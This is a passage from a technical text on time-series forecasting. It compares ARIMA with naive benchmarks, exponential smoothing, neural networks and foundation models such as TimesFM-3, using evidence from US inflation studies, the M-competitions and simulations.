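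A small model can compete with a large multi-equation model because the past of one variable reflects much of what happens elsewhere in the economy. If the economy follows a stable linear system, each variable on its own follows an ARIMA model. That ARIMA model leaves out the other variables, but it has only a few coefficients to estimate, while the large model has hundreds and also requires forecasts of outside inputs such as government spending.

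### Economic models against ARIMA, by horizon

For US inflation, the relative accuracy of forecasting methods changes with the horizon. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, forecast the GDP price index, a broad measure of prices, using quarterly data and a rolling origin. The table compares three of their methods. They refit the ARIMA(0,1,1) model each quarter to the latest ten years of data. The simple average, which Atkeson and Ohanian proposed in 2001, forecasts that inflation will equal its average over the last four quarters. The unemployment model is a Phillips curve, a regression that predicts inflation from its own past values and unemployment.

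The figures are root mean squared errors in percentage points, converted from Stock and Watson's relative squared errors. The target is average inflation over the whole period up to the horizon.

| Horizon | ARIMA, 1970–83 | Simple average, 1970–83 | Unemployment model, 1970–83 | ARIMA, 1984–2004 | Simple average, 1984–2004 | Unemployment model, 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.56 | 2.40 | 1.59 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
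| 2 quarters | 1.58 | 2.19 | 1.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 4 quarters | 1.75 | 1.95 | 1.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 8 quarters | 2.23 | 2.38 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Before 1984, the unemployment model and ARIMA were about equally accurate one quarter ahead, but the unemployment model's error was 17% smaller than ARIMA's two years ahead. After 1984, the two were still close at one quarter, but the unemployment model's error was 43% larger at two years.

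ARIMA's advantage over the simple average was greatest at short horizons. In the first period, its error was 35% lower at one quarter and 10% lower at a year. In the second, its error was 10% lower at one quarter, but the simple average was 2% better at a year. All these comparisons are imprecise. Stock and Watson put the standard error of a relative squared error at 0.05 to 0.20 for forecasts a year ahead, so the 2% difference is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

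The errors in the second period are smaller at four quarters than at one because averaging inflation over a year cancels some of the quarterly noise, not because the distant future is easier to predict. Averaging server load over longer steps had a similar effect.

### Smaller errors, smaller gains

Every method in the table became more accurate after 1984, while the gain from using ARIMA instead of the simple average shrank. Stock and Watson explain both changes with one model of inflation:

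πₜ = τₜ + nₜ, where τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here πₜ is inflation, τₜ is a trend that wanders by a random shock uₜ each quarter, and nₜ is noise that lasts one quarter. The trend is a random walk. Inflation itself then follows ARIMA(0,1,1):

πₜ = πₜ₋₁ + εₜ − θεₜ₋₁

The coefficient θ depends on how large the noise is compared with the trend shocks. If σ is the standard deviation of the innovations, the trend shocks have standard deviation (1 − θ)σ and the noise has standard deviation σ√θ. A high θ therefore means that the trend is steady and the data are noisy around it.

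The next table gives Stock and Watson's estimates, then the one-quarter errors the model implies for three forecasts. All rows except θ are in percentage points.

| | 1960–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical trend shock | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Typical noise | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| θ | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Error of ARIMA | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Error of the simple average | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| Error of no change from last quarter | 1.31 | 0.90 |

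The noise hardly changed, but the trend shocks shrank by more than two thirds, so forecast errors fell. A steadier trend makes the simple average a better forecast, since inflation four quarters ago still indicates today's trend well. ARIMA's implied advantage over the simple average drops from 13% to 2% because the two methods now work in nearly the same way.

Compared with repeating the last quarter's value, however, ARIMA's implied advantage grows from 4% to 16%. Repeating one noisy quarter is a poor forecast when the trend is steady. Whether inflation became harder to forecast thus depends partly on the choice of naive benchmark, and also on the more elaborate model. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* finds little change in accuracy over time when the benchmark is a noncausal autoregression, which relates inflation to its future values as well as its past ones.

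### A coefficient that drifts

θ determines how strongly the forecast responds to a surprise in inflation. If inflation has been steady at 2% and then jumps to 4%, the ARIMA forecast rises to 3.4% with θ = 0.28, but only to 2.7% with θ = 0.66. The forecast is the same for every later quarter, so a wrong θ makes it less accurate at all horizons.

Stock and Watson also estimated a version in which the sizes of the shocks change gradually. The implied θ was around 0.4 in the 1950s and 1960s, below 0.25 from the 1970s to 1983, and about 0.85 by 2004, so a single break in 1984 is a simplification.

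An old model can become useful again if the moving-average coefficient that fits the data returns to its earlier range. In 1977 Nelson and Schwert published an ARIMA model of monthly consumer prices with one difference and one moving-average term, estimated on data from 1953 to 1971. It forecast badly in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the trend was moving fast. Stock and Watson converted it to quarterly form and tested it on four price indexes at four horizons. For 1984–2004 it was the best of their real-time methods in 11 of the 16 cases, even though its coefficients were more than a decade old.

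Nobody in 1984 could have known that the old coefficients would work again, and Stock and Watson consider it imprudent to rely on fixed ones. They recommend either the model with changing shocks or an ARIMA model refitted to a ten-year window. The refitted model is simpler but adapts more slowly, and its accuracy fell relative to the simple average's in the late 1980s, when θ was rising quickly.

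### One model iterated, or one model per horizon

The standard ARIMA method makes what economists call an iterated forecast, reusing its own one-step forecasts as data. A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon. To forecast a year ahead with monthly data, for example, the analyst regresses each month's value on values known twelve months earlier.

Direct forecasts, which use a separate regression for each horizon, protect against a wrong one-step model. Suppose inflation follows the ARIMA(0,1,1) process with θ = 0.66, but the analyst predicts each change in inflation only from the previous change. In this process, consecutive changes have a correlation of −θ/(1 + θ²), or −0.46, and changes further apart are uncorrelated. After a rise of 1 point, the best forecast from that rise alone is that inflation will fall by 0.46 points and stay there. The iterated autoregression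 forecasts a fall of 0.46, then a rise of 0.21, and eventually settles 0.31 below the current level. It is right one quarter ahead and wrong at every later horizon. The direct regressions correctly forecast inflation 0.46 points below the current level at every horizon.

Direct forecasts use data less efficiently. Twenty years of monthly data contain 239 one-month changes but only nine two-year changes that don't overlap. The coefficients of a 24-month regression are therefore much less certain than those of a one-month model.

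Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger, so *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) tested the question on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. The series include output, employment, construction, interest rates and prices, and for most of them the forecasts start in 1979. The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's squared error to the iterated forecast's, so a figure above 1 means iterating was better.

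| Series and number of lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All other series, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All other series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Iterated forecasts were more accurate than direct forecasts in most cases, and their advantage grew with the horizon because the direct coefficients become more uncertain at longer horizons. The direct method's losses were larger than average for some series. With lags chosen by Akaike's criterion, its squared error at 24 months was at least 29% higher than the iterated method's for a tenth of all the series.

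Direct forecasts had an advantage only for prices, wages and money, and only when the autoregression had four lags. Marcellino and colleagues fitted models with a moving-average term to the eight wage and price series where direct forecasting helped most, and found coefficients between 0.50 and 0.94. An autoregression needs many lags to approximate such a term. With twelve lags the advantage of direct forecasts disappeared, so improving the one-step model was enough. An ARIMA model can include the moving-average term directly, with one coefficient.

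Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, reach a similar conclusion from theory and simulations. Iterated forecasts are more accurate in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation error matters most, while direct forecasts may be more accurate when the model's dynamics are wrong. Large samples help to explain why direct linear forecasts did so well in neural-network research. Most of the series that Zeng and colleagues tested have thousands of observations or more, while macroeconomists have a few hundred months of data.

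The result for prices also depends on the period. McCracken and McGillicuddy extended the comparison to conditional forecasts, which assume a future path for one of the variables. Over a similar sample, iterated forecasts were again slightly better. In the Great Moderation, the calmer period that began in the mid-1980s, direct forecasts improved markedly, especially for nominal series such as prices. A possible reason is that θ was higher in those years, as Stock and Watson estimated, so short autoregressions described inflation less well.

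### When the mean moves

A drifting coefficient makes forecasts somewhat worse, but a change in the average level of a series can make them much worse. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry call such a change a location shift, and in their theory it is the main cause of large, lasting forecast failures. Other changes, such as a new value of an autoregressive coefficient, matter much less as long as the mean does not change.

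In this example, inflation averages 2% for years, then its average rises to 6% in a single quarter. The table shows the average error of several forecasts in percentage points, ignoring ordinary noise. The first model is a stationary AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.7 that keeps the old mean of 2%. The others difference the series once and have no constant, so each forecasts the same value at every horizon.

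| Forecast made | AR(1), 1 quarter ahead | AR(1), 4 quarters ahead | No change | ARIMA(0,1,1), θ = 0.28 | ARIMA(0,1,1), θ = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the shift | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| After 1 quarter at 6% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| After 2 quarters | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| After 4 quarters | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| After 8 quarters | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

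In the first row, every method fails equally because no history up to that quarter contains the shift, just as no record of tourist arrivals to 2019 showed the effect of the border closures of 2020. For this reason, *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) places the break in its simulated series before the forecast origin.

The methods differ from the second row on. The AR(1) model's forecasts return to 2% inflation, so they miss in the same direction quarter after quarter. The error at horizon h is (1 − 0.7^h) times the 4-point shift, so it approaches 4 points at long horizons. Forecasts from differenced models don't revert to a fixed mean, and they recover once the new observations outweigh the old. A model with θ = 0.66, which suits calm periods, takes about two years to recover.

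Refitting the AR(1) model helps only slowly if the analyst keeps all the data. After 80 quarters at 2% and eight at 6%, the sample mean is still only 2.4%. The estimated coefficient also rises towards 1, because a single change in level makes a series look persistent, and the software may then difference the series.

This protection reduces accuracy when nothing shifts. In the 1984–2004 estimates, the no-change forecast recovers fastest from a shift, but its ordinary one-quarter-ahead error is 20% larger than that of the best ARIMA model.

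Output poses a further problem because its growth rate can shift as well as its level. If GDP has grown by 0.8% a quarter for decades and slows to 0.5%, a model with one difference and a constant keeps adding 0.8%. It overshoots by 0.3% next quarter and by 2.4% after two years. A model with a second difference would project the latest growth rate instead, but growth in a single quarter is noisy. If it typically varies by 0.6 percentage points, projecting the latest rate over two years gives an error of about 5.1%. The model with the outdated constant has a total error of about 2.9%, including the 2.4% overshoot. A forecaster is often better off re-estimating the average growth rate on recent data than differencing again.

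### Foundation models on economic data

Time-series foundation models offer another response to structural change, because their training covers many series that shifted or collapsed. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested three of them, Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai, on New Zealand's GDP growth from 1999 to 2024. The test was zero-shot, meaning the models received no training on the New Zealand data. The baselines included ARIMA, the no-change forecast and two Reserve Bank of New Zealand models.

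Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that foundation models can match or outperform classical models in both calm and volatile periods. All the models lost accuracy during sudden shocks, consistent with the theory of location shifts, but the foundation models recovered faster.

That evidence comes from one small economy and about a hundred quarters that include two major crises. All three foundation models came out after the pandemic, so they may have learned from other countries' data how growth collapsed and rebounded in 2020 and 2021. An ARIMA model fitted to data up to early 2020 had no such examples.

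The series also makes recovery look unusual because it measures growth from the same quarter a year earlier. If output falls by 10% in one quarter and returns to normal in the next, annual growth is −10%, then zero, and then +11% a year after the fall, when the bad quarter becomes the base for comparison. An ARIMA model of this series needs terms at lag 4 to anticipate the +11%, whereas a model of the level of GDP would predict it automatically.

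Ebrahim and colleagues avoided the overlap with training data by forecasting recent months. They used FRED-MD, a public database of monthly US economic series, and kept the 101 series that were complete from 1990 to June 2026. Each method received the 240 months to December 2024 and forecast the next 18. The foundation models included TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026 and whose documented training data end in 2023.

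The table shows the average MASE, scaled by the seasonal naive error in the earlier data. The combination averages the forecasts from AutoARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing and Theta. The column for the first ten months is calculated from the other two averages, assuming both come from the same forecasts.

| Method | All 18 months | January–October 2025 | November 2025–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
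| AutoARIMA | 0.540 | 0.39 | 0.722 |
| TiRex (foundation model) | 0.556 | 0.40 | 0.746 |
| Combination | 0.556 | 0.40 | 0.756 |
| TimesFM-3 (foundation model) | 0.607 | 0.41 | 0.857 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.70 | 1.145 |

AutoARIMA had the lowest average error, but its lead over TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant. Their median errors were close, at 0.411 and 0.426. A few series account for much of the gap in the averages, because TimesFM-3 continued recent movements too far. After the cuts in short-term interest rates in 2024, for example, it forecast much larger falls than occurred. Such mistakes grow with the horizon, and AutoARIMA's lead widened from about 3% in the first ten months to 16% in the last eight.

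AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 also had almost the same score (0.241 and 0.242) on a measure of accuracy across the whole forecast distribution. AutoARIMA's 80% intervals contained 91% of the actual values, so they were too wide in this period, whereas they are usually too narrow.

The test has one forecast origin, and all 101 series describe the same economy, so they amount to far fewer than 101 independent trials. The seasonal naive forecast is also an easy benchmark, because most FRED-MD series are already seasonally adjusted and copying last year's value ignores a year of growth or inflation. A no-change forecast from December 2024 would have been a harder benchmark, especially for interest rates and exchange rates.

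## The forecasting competitions: thousands of series, one to eighteen months ahead

Most of the tests discussed so far cover one series, or many series from a single economy, so one unusual year can decide the result. The M-competitions reduce that risk by averaging over hundreds or thousands of unrelated series. They are named after Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher at the French business school INSEAD, who organised the first. The organisers hold back the last values of every series, collect forecasts from many methods and compare the average errors at each horizon.

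### Box-Jenkins by hand on 111 series

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the first competition, which compared 24 methods on 1,001 series (181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly). The forecasts ran to six years, eight quarters or 18 months ahead. Experts ran their own methods, nearly all of them automatically. But the Box-Jenkins procedure took an analyst more than an hour per series, so Allan Andersen modelled only every ninth one, 111 in all.

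*Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) collects responses from seven outside experts and most of the participants. The competition didn't support the earlier view among academic forecasters, which Makridakis said he had shared, that Box-Jenkins was the most accurate method available. Everette Gardner, a US Navy forecaster, saw no important advantage for Box-Jenkins in the results. By Makridakis's count, simple exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data was the best method one step ahead, and a commercial system called FORSYS was the best from six steps on. FORSYS shrinks the trend as the horizon grows. Gardner thought this explained its success, because most other methods overshot at long horizons.

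The competitions' main benchmark is Naive 2, a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. It removes the seasonal pattern from the data, repeats the last value and restores the pattern. Robert McLaughlin, a commentator on the competitions, compared 15 methods on 68 monthly series and found that only six beat this benchmark. Any of the others that beat a plain no-change forecast did so only by getting the seasonal pattern right.

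All the forecasts for a series came from one origin, and the choice of origin can change the measured error substantially. David Pack of Union Carbide used Box and Jenkins's model to forecast the airline passenger series from each of seven consecutive months. The average squared error over the following year was 2.4 times as large from the worst origin as from the best, and over the second year 4.9 times as large.

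Averaging over many series removes much but not all of this variation. One step ahead on the 111 series, Box-Jenkins had an average percentage error of 10.3%, against 9.8% for an automatic method called AEP. Andersen and another participant, Robert Carbone, then moved the forecast origin through the held-back data and collected 1,528 one-step errors for each method. Box-Jenkins now had the lower error, 9.8% against 10.2%. Carbone considered the differences minor, and a half-point gap between two methods in a single-origin competition is weak evidence that either is better.

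The choice of error measure also affected the ranking. Andersen preferred a geometric mean of squared errors, which limits the influence of a few very bad forecasts. On that measure, Box-Jenkins was slightly better than simpler methods at short horizons on quarterly and monthly data, which fits the textbook advice, but the choice of method made no real difference at longer horizons.

### Errors by horizon in M2 and M3

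The second competition, M2, reported in 1993, tested forecasting in real time and gave judgement a larger role. In *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, Makridakis and Hibon (1997) compared M2's errors by horizon with those of the 1982 competition and a smaller study from 1979. Simple exponential smoothing was more accurate than Box-Jenkins overall and at most horizons. Naive 2 also beat Box-Jenkins, by a smaller margin.

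The M3 competition, published in 2000, used 3,003 series. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) recalculated the original errors and added newer software, including Hyndman and Khandakar's automatic ARIMA. The table gives the symmetric MAPE in percent.

| Steps ahead | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | Theta | Naive 2 | ARIMA ÷ Naive 2 |
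|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.58 | 8.54 | 8.40 | 10.45 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 11.84 | 11.39 | 11.31 | 13.63 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 14.58 | 14.20 | 13.92 | 15.76 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 13.08 | 12.62 | 11.98 | 14.51 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 14.03 | 13.45 | 13.23 | 15.99 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 18.44 | 17.00 | 16.36 | 19.32 | 0.95 |
| 18 | 20.00 | 19.20 | 18.36 | 20.70 | 0.97 |

ARIMA's error was 18% lower than the benchmark's at one step ahead but only 3% lower at 18 steps. Theta was more accurate than ARIMA at every horizon shown, by 2% at the first step and 8% at the last.

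The rows cover different sets of series, because the yearly series stop after six steps and the quarterly ones after eight. This is why the errors fall between six and eight steps. Only monthly series remain from nine steps on, and on those ARIMA's advantage over Naive 2 still fell from 12% a year ahead to 3% at 18 months. Averaged over all horizons, ARIMA beat Naive 2 clearly on monthly data (14.9 against 16.9), slightly on yearly data (17.1 against 17.9) and not at all on quarterly data (10.01 against 9.95). Automatic ARIMA also lost its advantage within a year in the tourism competition.

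Most of the apparent improvement in ARIMA's accuracy since 1982 probably comes from data that were easier to forecast. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, note that ARIMA's error on monthly data was 17.9% in the first competition and 11.3% on their M3 sample. They attribute the drop mainly to automatic model selection with Akaike's criterion, but the two figures come from different series. On M3's 3,003 series, an automatic Box-Jenkins program that took part in the competition had an average error of 13.99, against 13.94 for the newer ARIMA software. The older program was more accurate at 18 steps.

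### Differencing and the trend

These results are puzzling because simple exponential smoothing is a special case of ARIMA. A family of models that includes the winner should do at least as well as the winner, unless the procedure for choosing a model from the family goes wrong. To find the step responsible, Makridakis and Hibon ran an automatic Box-Jenkins program on all 1,001 series from the first competition and tried alternatives to each step.

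| Change to the procedure | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Remove the season before fitting and restore it afterwards | Slightly lower throughout, but not statistically significant |
| Take logarithms or another power transformation | Slightly lower, with a gain that grows with the horizon and is significant only at 18 steps |
| Fit a straight-line trend instead of differencing | Slightly higher at short horizons, slightly lower at long ones, mainly 15 to 18 steps |
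| Damp the trend instead of differencing | Consistently lower |
| Always use AR(1), AR(2) or ARMA(1,1) on seasonally adjusted data | As low or lower |

The last row suggests that much of an analyst's usual work on correlations and residuals does not improve accuracy. The exception was moving-average models, since always using MA(1) or MA(2) was less accurate than the full procedure at short horizons, though more accurate at long ones.

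The rows on trends matter most. A straight line fitted to the whole history projects the average past slope, which is more useful for forecasts a year or more ahead. Differencing responds more to recent movements, which are more useful for the next few months. Both methods can project growth that never slows over the whole forecast, but few real trends last that long.

A damped trend adds less growth at each step. If a series stands at 100 and has recently risen by 2 a month, a full trend forecasts 102 next month and 136 in 18 months. With damping, where the first monthly rise is 1.8 and each later rise is 0.9 times the one before, the forecasts are 101.8 and 115.3. Damping hardly changes the next month's forecast but removes more than half of the forecast growth over 18 months. If growth is equally likely to continue in full or to stop at once, the root mean squared error at 18 months is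 25.5 for the full trend and 18.2 for the damped one.

Makridakis and Hibon tried four ways of damping the trend, and all four were consistently more accurate than differencing. One was simple exponential smoothing of the trend, which gives a flat line, so even forecasting no further growth was better than extending the trend that differencing implied. Combining ARMA terms with the trends used by the successful smoothing methods was slightly more accurate than using those methods alone. They concluded that differencing, the "I" in ARIMA, was the weak point.

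They chose and tested these alternatives on the same held-back data, so the gains may be somewhat too large. M3 offers an independent check because its entries included three versions of exponential smoothing that differ mainly in their trend. Makridakis and colleagues reproduce these errors (symmetric MAPE, percent) from the original M3 results.

| Type of trend | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 12 steps | 18 steps |
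|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 |
| Full | 9.0 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 20.2 |
| Damped | 8.8 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 18.9 |

The full trend was more accurate than no trend one step ahead but less accurate from four steps on. The damped trend beat both at every horizon in the table. Even when a series contains a trend, a method can harm the forecast by extending it too far.

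This criticism of ARIMA is weaker than it sounds, because an ARIMA(1,1,1) forecast without a constant levels off, as a damped trend does. Only models with a constant or a second difference project growth without limit, so for a forecast of a year or more it is worth checking whether the software has chosen one.

### What an expert adds

Some Box-Jenkins users objected to how the competitions tested their methods. Paul Newbold, who had run an earlier and much smaller comparison with Clive Granger in which Box-Jenkins did well, argued in the 1983 commentary that real forecasters think about the subject, plot the data and look for outliers, so a contest that leaves out these steps tests the methods in a way nobody would use them. He suggested that journals publish careful case studies instead. Pack similarly defended spending an hour on a series when a few important forecasts were at stake,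 but accepted that nobody would do this for a thousand products.

Andersen modelled the 111 series by hand, which allows a partial test of whether hand modelling improves accuracy. Makridakis and Hibon compared his errors with those of an automatic program on the same series and found them about equal. Earlier automatic packages had also matched his accuracy. Carbone reported a separate experiment in which neither expertise, individual analysis nor adjusting the forecasts by judgement improved accuracy.

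So an expert's choice of orders adds little to what software can do. Newbold's claim was broader, though, and Andersen's work did not really test it. Andersen's software didn't plot a series until he had formulated a tentative model. He never adjusted a forecast by judgement, and he replaced a model only if its forecasts went negative. He also had no special knowledge of the firms and industries behind the numbers. Such knowledge can matter a great deal. For example, a retailer knows when next year's sale will be, and in April 2020 a tourism forecaster knew that the borders were closed.

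Makridakis replied that a manufacturer with a thousand products needs automatic forecasts, however well an expert could forecast one of them. He also argued that case studies don't settle disputes. When Chatfield and Prothero published a Box-Jenkins case study with poor results in 1973, critics accused them of misusing the method. This second argument is strong, because if every failure is the analyst's fault, no evidence could count against the method.

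### Neural networks on the M3 series

By 2018 the main rival to ARIMA was machine learning. Makridakis and colleagues compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning ones on the 1,045 longest monthly series from M3, holding back the last 18 months for testing. They trained a separate model on each series. The LSTM, the type of network that beat SARIMA on server load, had an error of 11.7% one month ahead, against 7.2% for ARIMA and 8.6% for Naive 2. Of the networks, only the two best went on to the full 18-month test.

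In 2022, Makridakis, Spiliotis and co-authors tested four types of deep network on the same series, training each network on all the series together. They trained 50 copies of each type and took the median of all 200 forecasts. The table gives the symmetric MAPE, in percent, from both studies.

| Study | Method | 1–6 months | 7–12 months | 13–18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ARIMA | 8.93 | 11.08 | 13.84 |
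| 2018 | Exponential smoothing | 9.07 | 10.98 | 13.74 |
| 2018 | Theta | 8.96 | 10.53 | 13.19 |
| 2018 | Naive 2 | 10.78 | 12.46 | 15.08 |
| 2018 | Best neural network | 9.39 | 12.08 | 14.80 |
| 2022 | ARIMA | 9.55 | 11.03 | 15.36 |
| 2022 | Median of ARIMA and exponential smoothing | 8.93 | 10.31 | 13.66 |
| 2022 | Median of 200 deep networks | 8.83 | 9.90 | 12.50 |

In a 2018 comparison, the better statistical methods forecast more accurately than the neural networks at every horizon. The set-up favoured the networks in one respect, because the researchers prepared the data in whichever way gave a standard network the lowest error on the held-back months. But each network had at most 126 observations to learn from and used only the last few months as inputs. A standard network had a smaller error than ARIMA on the training data but a larger one on the new data.

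Training on all the series at once eased the shortage of data. On average, none of the four types of deep network beat exponential smoothing, even with 50 copies of a type combined. Combining all four types, for 200 networks in total, improved accuracy. Compared with the median of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, this combination was 8% worse one month ahead, about equal at three and four months, and 8% better at 18 months. The networks took about 14 days of computing time, excluding more than 7,000 hours of tuning, while the two statistical methods took 78 minutes.

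On all 3,003 M3 series, the networks' average error was 12.3, compared with 13.0 for the statistical combination and 12.7 for the best statistical method in the comparison. The gap between the networks and the statistical methods was zero one step ahead and 10% at 18 steps.

The two ARIMA rows cover the same 1,045 series but differ by 1.5 points at the longest horizons, where ARIMA was better than Naive 2 in 2018 and slightly worse in 2022. The 2018 study may have fitted ARIMA to transformed data and the 2022 study to untransformed data, which would fit the 1997 finding that transformations help most at long horizons. The difference between the two ARIMA runs is larger than the gap between the deep networks and the statistical combination.

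### Fitting for one step or for eighteen

Makridakis and colleagues suggest that the deep networks gained most at long horizons because they were trained on errors over the whole horizon, while ARIMA and exponential smoothing choose their coefficients to minimise one-step errors. To check this, they fitted exponential smoothing with a trend to the 1,045 series twice, once to minimise the one-step error and once to minimise the average error over 18 steps. The one-step version was more accurate at short horizons and less accurate at long ones.

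Earlier evidence is mixed on whether fitting a model to the horizon being forecast improves accuracy. Taylor's minute-by-minute electricity forecasts improved when he fitted the model to errors 30 minutes ahead. But Makridakis ran nearly the same experiment on the 1,001 series in 1983, fitting the same type of smoothing separately for each horizon, and found little difference. In the 2018 study, networks trained to forecast all 18 months directly did worse than networks that reused their own one-step forecasts (errors of 13.5 against 12.3). Most direct forecasts of US economic series also did worse than forecasts that reused one-step forecasts.

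Differences in the amount of data could explain why these results conflict, as they could for direct and iterated forecasts of economic series. A ten-year monthly series contains only six non-overlapping 18-month periods, while a network trained on a thousand such series has thousands. An ARIMA model is fitted to one series at a time, so it has far less data for fitting a distant horizon directly.

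### M4 and the 2026 rescoring

M4, held in 2018, had 100,000 series. Statistical methods again beat pure machine learning in most cases, but the two best entries combined both. Slawek Smyl's winning entry joined exponential smoothing to a recurrent neural network. The runner-up, FFORMA, used machine learning to set the weights for combining several statistical forecasts.

In 2026 Ebrahim and colleagues rescored the last 18 months of the M4 competition on a random sample of 1,000 monthly series, adding current software and foundation models to the original entries. M4's score divides a method's symmetric MAPE and its MASE by those of the Naive 2 benchmark and averages the two ratios, so lower is better. AutoARIMA's symmetric MAPE was 92% of the benchmark's and its MASE was 86%, which gives a score of 0.891.

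| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| FFORMA (2nd in 2018) | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid (1st in 2018) | 0.848 |
| TimesFM-3 (foundation model, 2026) | 0.862 |
| Mean of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.891 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.900 |
| Theta | 0.926 |
| Naive 2 | 1.000 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 |

Four of the original entries, with scores from 0.831 to 0.849, beat every foundation model in the test. TimesFM-3 scored about the same as the entries that had finished fifth to seventh. Small gaps in the table mean little because the original entries' scores on this sample differ from their published monthly scores by up to 0.03.

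AutoARIMA beat Theta here, the reverse of the M3 result, most likely because the series were longer. Ebrahim and colleagues sampled only series with at least ten years of training data, and half had more than 23 years, whereas the longest monthly series in M3 had 126 months. ARIMA has more to estimate than Theta, so it gains more from a long history. Its lead disappears when both methods use only the last two or four years of data.

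A simple average of three classical forecasts scored within 0.006 of TimesFM-3. In a wider test on the same series, with up to three forecast origins a year apart, TimesFM-3 had an average MASE of 0.914, AutoARIMA 0.923 and the average of the three 0.907. The differences from TimesFM-3 were not statistically significant. The documented real-world training data for TimesFM-3 do not include the M4 monthly series, but its developers have not fully described the synthetic data, so its score may slightly overstate its accuracy. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 76% of the actual values in the official test period, compared with 78% for AutoARIMA and 72% for Theta.

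## Simulated series: what ARIMA does when the true process is known

When ARIMA is less accurate than another method on a competition series, it is hard to tell whether the model's assumptions were false or its coefficients were badly estimated, because nobody knows what process produced the series. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the process and can therefore separate the two explanations.

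Simulation also avoids a problem with testing foundation models on public data, because a series generated for the experiment can't have been in their training data. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), Google's announcement of the model, reports large gains over other models on major benchmarks, but such models may have trained on the benchmark series. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a count by Meyer and colleagues, who found that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate foundation models had never appeared in any model's training data.

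### Nine processes at four lengths

For each of nine processes, Ebrahim and colleagues drew 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 7,200 series. Every method forecast the next 12 steps. The classical methods received the true seasonal period, 12, for the two seasonal processes, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers.

The table gives the ratios of AutoARIMA's average MASE to that of a naive forecast and to that of TimesFM-3. The naive forecast is seasonal for the two seasonal processes and no-change for the rest. A ratio below 1 means AutoARIMA was more accurate.

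| Process | vs naive, 24 observations | vs naive, 200 | vs TimesFM-3, 24 | vs TimesFM-3, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 1.20 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| SARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)12 | 2.22 | 0.84 | 1.73 | 0.76 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 1.38 | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.91 |
| Level with one sudden jump | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
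| Growth that levels off | 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Intermittent demand | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| AR(1) with GARCH errors | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

Before running any forecasts, the researchers predicted that the classical methods would win on the first five processes, where one of those methods contains the true model, and that they would win by most on the shortest series. The opposite happened at 24 observations. Over all 36 combinations, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 and AutoARIMA in 10. AutoARIMA was the only classical method that TimesFM-3 did not clearly beat. Between the two, TimesFM-3 had 11 statistically significant wins and AutoARIMA had 9.

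TimesFM-3 may have trained on the same kinds of process, though not on these series. Its training set includes synthetic data, and SARIMA is an obvious way to generate such data. *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026) lists a randomised SARIMA process among eleven generators for training foundation models. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) describes how to draw SARIMA coefficients at random without producing series that explode. Ebrahim and colleagues looked for an effect of familiarity and found that, at matched difficulty, TimesFM-3's advantage over AutoARIMA was 4 to 6% larger on the processes that no classical family contains. Either familiarity or AutoARIMA's wrong assumptions would produce that gap.

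### How many seasonal cycles a model needs

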